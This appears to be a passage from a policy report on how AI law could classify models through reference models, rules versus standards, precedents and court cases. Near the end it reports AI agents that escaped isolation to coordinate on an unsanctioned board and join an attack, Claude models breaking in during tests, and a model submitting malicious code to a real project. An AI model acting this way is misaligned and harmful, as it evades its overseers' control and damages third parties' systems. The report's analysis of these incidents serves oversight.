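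An average score can also hide a missing skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress. The best earlier open-weight model scored 24 percent. But K3 did not reach the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading closed models reached it in 20 on average. K3 was closer to them on the long network attack, finishing one attempt in ten, compared with six or seven in ten for the best.

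General tests are the worst guide for comparing a model with a reference model. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that when K3.1 Pro came out in October, the testing company Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 at 53. Another part of the Code exempts a model from all its security commitments if the model's capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. If general scores decided this, OpenAI could stop protecting Astra against theft under the Code, because Astra scored two points below the downloadable K3.1 Pro. The exemption makes sense only because nobody needs to steal what they can download, so the Code should specify that "capabilities" means each dangerous skill.

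To call two models alike, evaluators therefore need to test both on each dangerous skill, using tasks as long and difficult as a real attack, with the same tools and the same effort to bring out each model's abilities. These tests take most of the work of a full assessment, which the comparison was meant to avoid.

### What a model in use can teach

The best argument for reference models is that many people have already used them. A model with millions of users has received requests that no tester imagined, so its record covers situations that test scores do not. The Code requires companies to collect evidence of this use from user feedback, incident reports, bug bounties, and monitoring of public forums and known malware. Evidence of harm counts too, since a serious incident involving a similar model can oblige a company to update its report on its own model.

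If testers can still run the reference model, they can also give it and the new model the same questions on the same day, so errors in the questions affect both. They only have to find out whether the new model does better, without deciding what score is dangerous. The comparison fails if the test is so easy that both models score near 100 percent.

Experience with a model is better evidence about frequent harms than about rare ones. If a model caused one disaster every five years on average, the chance of six months without one would be e^(−0.1), or about 90 percent, so six months without a disaster would be almost no evidence that the risk was absent. If it led to one serious fraud a week, or 26 on average in six months, a six-month period without any would be practically impossible. Experience also depends on the safeguards in place, so a clean record for a closed model is poor evidence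 about an open-weight model with the same scores.

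## Who decides the cases, and what it costs

A precedent, a worked example or a reference model helps only if somebody compares new cases with it, and each comparison costs money. Lawmakers therefore have to choose who will decide doubtful cases, and work out whether deciding them one by one costs less than writing a rule in advance.

### Verbs, not nouns

The best-known argument for deciding case by case is *You Might Be a Robot*, by the American law professors Casey and Lemley (2020). They argue that nobody, including experts, has produced a decent definition of robots or AI, and that there may be no right one. The words cover many fast-changing technologies, and robots are getting harder to tell from people and from "dumb" machines. Even a careful definition may soon cover too much, too little or nothing that matters.

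One of their examples is a California law on social media bots, which defines a bot so broadly that a person might count as one just for owning a smartphone. Another is the federal safety standards for cars, which assumed that only humans can drive and so could keep driverless cars off the road even if they drove better than people.

Their main advice is to regulate behavior ("verbs, not nouns") wherever possible. In an example of theirs that Schuett quotes, lawmakers don't have to decide whether a partly autonomous car is a robot, because they need "rules that regulate unsafe driving behavior".

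Some laws do have to tell robots from other things. For these, Casey and Lemley recommend deciding case by case, a method they call Turing's Razor. The name refers to the computer scientist Alan Turing, who in 1950 replaced the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether a questioner could tell a machine's written answers from a person's. Casey and Lemley offer six functional criteria for these "I know it when I see it" decisions, and think courts are generally better placed than legislators to apply them. If a law must have a definition, they want regulators to write it and want it to be as short-term as possible. They give legislators the smallest role, presumably because statutes are harder to change than regulations or court decisions.

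### A statute about a verb

Weitzel (2025), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, collected 100 definitions of AI from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used definitions that would cover a sundial or a dollar-store calculator, and a third had no definition. This supports Casey and Lemley's complaint, but Weitzel draws the opposite conclusion, that lawmakers can't regulate a technology until they can define it. Weitzel proposes a definition but doubts that any single one will suit every field, and so says legislators should consider for each law whether covering too much or too little would be worse. In practice this is close to Casey and Lemley's short-term definitions.

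Schuett's objection to leaving the definition to courts applies to Turing's Razor too, because the courts' decisions, taken together, would also have to be precise and fit the law's purpose.

Rules about behavior can also become outdated. Dickinson, who shares Casey and Lemley's preference for courts, gives the example of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1980s statute against hacking. It forbids people to access a computer without authorization or to "exceed authorized access". Once most people worked on computers, this wording could make it a crime to check private email at work against the employer's policy. Federal appeals courts disagreed for years about how to read it.

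The Supreme Court settled the question in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*, the case of a police officer who had looked up a license plate for private reasons. It held, six to three, that the phrase covers people who obtain information they have no right to see, but not people who misuse information they are allowed to see. The statute's verb had become outdated because accessing computers had become ordinary. A court did fix the problem, as Casey and Lemley would hope, but it took more than thirty years.

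Regulating behavior doesn't always remove the need for a definition either. A ban on training dangerous models regulates behavior, but a developer can't follow it without knowing which models count as dangerous.

### When a rule pays for itself

A rule takes more effort to write than a standard but less to interpret. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow uses this difference to compare their costs, counting the cost of interpretation both for people deciding what to do and for officials judging them afterwards. A "case" here therefore includes every time a company asks its lawyers whether the law applies.

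Suppose a rule costs R to write and r per case, while a standard costs S to write and s per case. For N cases, the rule costs R + rN and the standard S + sN, so the rule is cheaper when

N > (R − S) / (s − r)

If R = 40, S = 5, r = 1 and s = 6, the two cost the same at 35 / 5 = 7 cases, and the rule is cheaper from the eighth. If changes in technology force the legislature to rewrite the rule twice, writing it costs 120 in total, and the break-even point rises to 115 / 5 = 23 cases.

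This assumes every case under the standard costs the same. If decisions bind later officials, each one should make the next case easier. Suppose the extra cost of a case under the standard starts at 5 and falls by a tenth with each decision, to 4.5, then 4.05, and so on. These extra costs never total more than 50, however many cases there are.

| | The rule is cheaper after |
| --- | --- |
| Rule written once, decisions don't bind | 7 cases |
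| Rule written three times, decisions don't bind | 23 cases |
| Rule written once, decisions bind | 11 cases |
| Rule written three times, decisions bind and stay useful | never |
| Rule written three times, decisions bind but become useless at each rewrite | 41 cases |

The last row assumes that cases are spread evenly between rewrites. In the table, case-by-case decisions have their largest advantage when they outlast the rules they replace. The advantage is smaller if a new kind of model makes both the rule and the old decisions obsolete. Decisions also need to include reasons to lower costs this much, because a decision without reasons settles few other cases.

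The arithmetic leaves out the damage from mistakes. Kaplow notes that people are more likely to comply with the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires. If an unclear standard leads one developer to release a dangerous model without testing it, the damage could easily exceed all the legal costs in the table.

### Few firms, but not so few models

*Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) applies Kaplow's comparison to AI in general and favors rules, because officials will apply the law very often as AI spreads through daily life. This reasoning fits hiring software, where thousands of employers and suppliers need an answer to the same question.

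*From Principles to Rules* (2024) points out that only a handful of AI systems and developers can be at the frontier at any time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that this small number lets a regulator promptly and thoroughly review each developer's own argument that its model is safe. It adds that rules for these models are hard to specify, because experts disagree about the risks and developers have more information than the regulator and get it sooner.

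But a few firms can release many models. Kumar and Manning forecast 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run. With 15 models a year and the costs above, a rule that the regulator rewrites every year costs 40 + 15 = 55 a year. A standard costs 90 if decisions don't bind, and about 55 if they bind but are useless after a year. On these invented numbers, the rule and the standard with binding decisions cost about the same, so the small number of firms doesn't settle which is cheaper. That depends more on how long a decision about one year's models remains useful.

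Having few firms also creates a problem that Kaplow's comparison doesn't include. Officials who judge the same five companies year after year depend on them for information. Dickinson warns that the largest technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Individual decisions are also harder for outsiders to follow than a published rule.

### Fair notice

A developer may learn what a standard required only when a court or regulator decides the case. That is tolerable if the result is an order to run more tests, but much less so if the result is a heavy fine or prison.

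In 1926 the US Supreme Court considered an Oklahoma law that made it a crime for state contractors to pay less than the "current rate" of daily wages in the locality. Wages varied, and it was unclear which rate was the current one or where the locality ended. The Court held that a law violates due process if people of ordinary intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning". The EU's principle of legal certainty serves the same purpose.

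American courts accept more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones, and they limit how far judges may extend a criminal law. In 1960 two Black students sat down in the restaurant section of a South Carolina drugstore and refused to leave. The state's trespass law forbade entering after a warning to stay out, and the students had received no warning before they entered. The state's highest court upheld their convictions by reading the law to cover people who stay after being told to leave. In *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964) the Supreme Court reversed the convictions because the students could not have foreseen that reading.

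This restricts Casey and Lemley's method. A court that decides for the first time that some new system counts as a robot can usually apply the decision to the defendant in a civil suit, but not in a criminal case if nobody could have expected the result. Legislators can reduce the problem by punishing only people who knew the relevant facts, which helped the drug-analogue law survive in *McFadden*. They can also separate classification from punishment. A regulator could decide that a model falls under the law, give the developer time to comply, and fine the developer only if it still doesn't comply.

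### Asking in advance

Another remedy is to let companies ask for a ruling before they act. An American taxpayer can pay the IRS for a private ruling on the tax treatment of a planned deal. The IRS publishes these rulings without the taxpayers' names, but other taxpayers may not cite them as precedent, so only the taxpayer who asked can rely on the answer.

The US Justice Department offers something similar for a criminal statute, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. A company that isn't sure whether a planned payment abroad would count as bribery can request an opinion, which the department must give within 30 days of receiving all the information it needs. A favorable opinion creates a presumption that the payment is legal. Companies rarely use this process, and the department has published fewer than a hundred opinions in more than forty years. One likely reason is that a company has to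 show its plan to the people who could prosecute it.

AI developers might hesitate for the same reason, but they have more to gain from an advance ruling, because a large training run is expensive and the law may impose duties once the run starts. But before training, the regulator can judge only the planned compute, data and methods, so an advance ruling would probably have to depend on later test results.

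Unlike the Commerce Department's order on Mythos and Fable, a ruling with published reasons also helps companies that didn't ask for it. The regulator must also follow the right procedure, or courts may strike down its exemplars, as they did with some of the IRS's tax listings.

The AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines for breaking the Act, though it remains liable for harm to others. The authority's final report on the sandbox would make a well-documented exemplar. But the authority may publish it only if the company agrees, and the company has little reason to share it with competitors.

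### Do past cases make for better decisions?

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested whether people and language models decide better from past cases than from written guidelines. In one task, the decision-maker judged whether moderators of a Reddit community should keep or remove a comment. The comments came from three communities, which discuss the coronavirus, video games and personal conflicts. In the other task, the decision-maker rated how toxic a social media post was on a scale from 1 to 5, trying to match the ratings of one of two groups. Both groups had seen toxic posts before, but only one had been targeted by them.

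The participants were 35 Reddit users and 60 people from a survey platform. Some worked from the usual guidelines. Others saw the 15 past cases whose text was most similar to the new case and marked each as a precedent or as not applicable. The outcomes of the cases they marked as precedents then determined the decision. Language models did both versions of the task.

Chen and Zhang measured how often the decisions matched those the community or group had actually made. They did not directly measure whether two people would decide the same case the same way.

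| Community or group | People: gain from using cases | Language models: gain from using cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coronavirus | 23.3 points | 23.9 points |
| Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Personal conflicts | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Toxicity, seen but not targeted | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity, seen and targeted | 19.1 | 20.8 |

The gains are large, but the evidence is stronger for the models than for people. With only 95 people in the experiment, at most one of the four significant results for people survives a standard correction for testing five groups. All four significant results for the models survive it.

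Participants who used past cases also gave their own final decision, which could differ from what their chosen precedents implied. In four of the five groups, these free decisions were not significantly better than decisions made from guidelines, so reading similar cases helped little, and the improvement came from making the chosen precedents binding. The exception was the personal-conflicts group, which gained 20 points when people decided freely. Non-binding examples, such as those in the European Commission's guidelines, may therefore help less than their number suggests.

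The test favored past cases in one respect, because the correct answer was whatever the community had decided, and past decisions contain more information about that than a short list of guidelines does. But a regulator usually has to serve a purpose as well as match past decisions, some of which may have been wrong.

A newer experiment, though not a replication, shows that wrong decisions in past cases can change how a model decides a new one. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models requests for refunds, warranty repairs and similar benefits, along with the written policy and three nearly identical past cases. In one example, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a rented apartment ran out after ten minutes. Without past cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in three of six attempts. It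 never approved the request when the three past cases were labeled "deny", and always did when the same cases were labeled "approve".

Changing the labels raised that model's approval rate by 39 points across 65 close calls. Telling it that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect to 22 points. Three other models also followed the labels, but Claude Opus 5.5 and the two larger GPT models showed no clear tendency to do so.

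Even so, the strongest models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, agreed with a panel of human judges 20 and 15 points less often when they saw correctly decided past cases than when they saw none. Contrast may explain this, since having only ten minutes of hot water can seem like a minor complaint beside an apartment with no running water. Yao and colleagues chose requests that were difficult for DeepSeek, so the figures don't describe ordinary cases. Together, the two experiments suggest that cases help when they add information missing from the written rules, and can mislead when the rules are already sufficient.

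Human judges don't always follow precedent either. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) follows an earlier study by the same researchers, in which OpenAI's GPT consistently followed the relevant precedent, however sympathetically they portrayed the defendant, and decided much as law students did. Changing its instructions didn't make it decide like professional judges. The researchers doubt that every departure from precedent by a judge is an error. A judge who always followed the closest precedent would probably have ruled for Buick in 1916.

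### Where AI cases would come from

*Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) examined 559 US federal court opinions, from 2006 to April 2026, in which AI mattered to the dispute. Most would be little use for classifying AI systems, though courts are the obvious source of cases. In 217, the issue was the use of AI in the legal process itself, such as filing documents written by a chatbot. Another 135 concerned intellectual property. Only 38 were mainly about harmful conduct and 22 about discrimination.

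The opinions also leave out facts that a later court would need. In 136 of the 342 opinions that weren't about AI in legal proceedings, the judge mentioned AI without saying what kind of system it was. A later court can't compare a new system with one described only as "AI-enabled".

Many suits end before a judge considers what the AI did. The plaintiff may be unable to show a concrete injury, may have accepted a contract that requires private arbitration, or may be blocked by the law that protects online platforms from liability for their users' content. Courts also generally require harm that has already happened. Yu and Hutson compared the opinions with a public database of AI incidents, about a quarter of which (261) involved safety failures and limitations of AI systems. They found no clear counterpart to this category in the opinions. Nobody has a reason to sue over a near miss with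 a powerful model, though it may be exactly the kind of case a regulator wants to learn from.

State governments have started to bring larger cases. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users. A ruling would probably settle what a company may tell the public about a chatbot. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show which chatbots need stricter rules.

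California's suit of 16 November could set a better precedent for frontier models. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). If a court decided which precautions OpenAI should have taken when testing agents, other developers could compare their tests with OpenAI's. But a trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and even a decision by California's highest court would settle only California law.

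Published investigations contain far more of the facts. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic published its own assessment of four break-ins by Claude models during tests.

After Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during one of the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. This did not reduce the rate of attacks. Replaying a scenario lets an investigator change one fact at a time to see whether it matters. A court can't rerun an accident, so later judges have to infer from the court's reasoning which facts were important.

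These reports can serve as exemplars, but nobody with legal authority used them to decide whether a developer had crossed a line, so they don't bind anyone. The developer may also have written them itself, or the outside writers may depend on it for access to logs and unreleased models. If courts could use the reports to decide lawsuits, companies would have a reason to share less. In aviation, American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of suits for damages. This encourages candor, but it also means that the most careful account of a crash can't become the basis of a precedent.

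Settlements further reduce the number of precedents. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, and accepted that its app could count as a product for some claims about defects. In January 2026 the company agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. A settlement can be the best result for both sides, but other companies and families learn little from it. A company facing many similar suits can also settle those it expects to lose and fight the rest, which would make the precedents more favorable to companies than the disputes as a whole would justify.

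Cases that don't settle take years. The plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday* sued in 2023 over hiring software that allegedly disadvantages applicants over 40. In the first two years, the court decided only preliminary questions, such as whether the software's supplier could be liable as well as the employers who used it.

A regulator that classifies models itself doesn't have to wait for a plaintiff, and it can publish its decisions along with any test results that reveal no trade secrets. It would do best to start with models that are hard to classify, because developers learn little from a decision about an obvious case.
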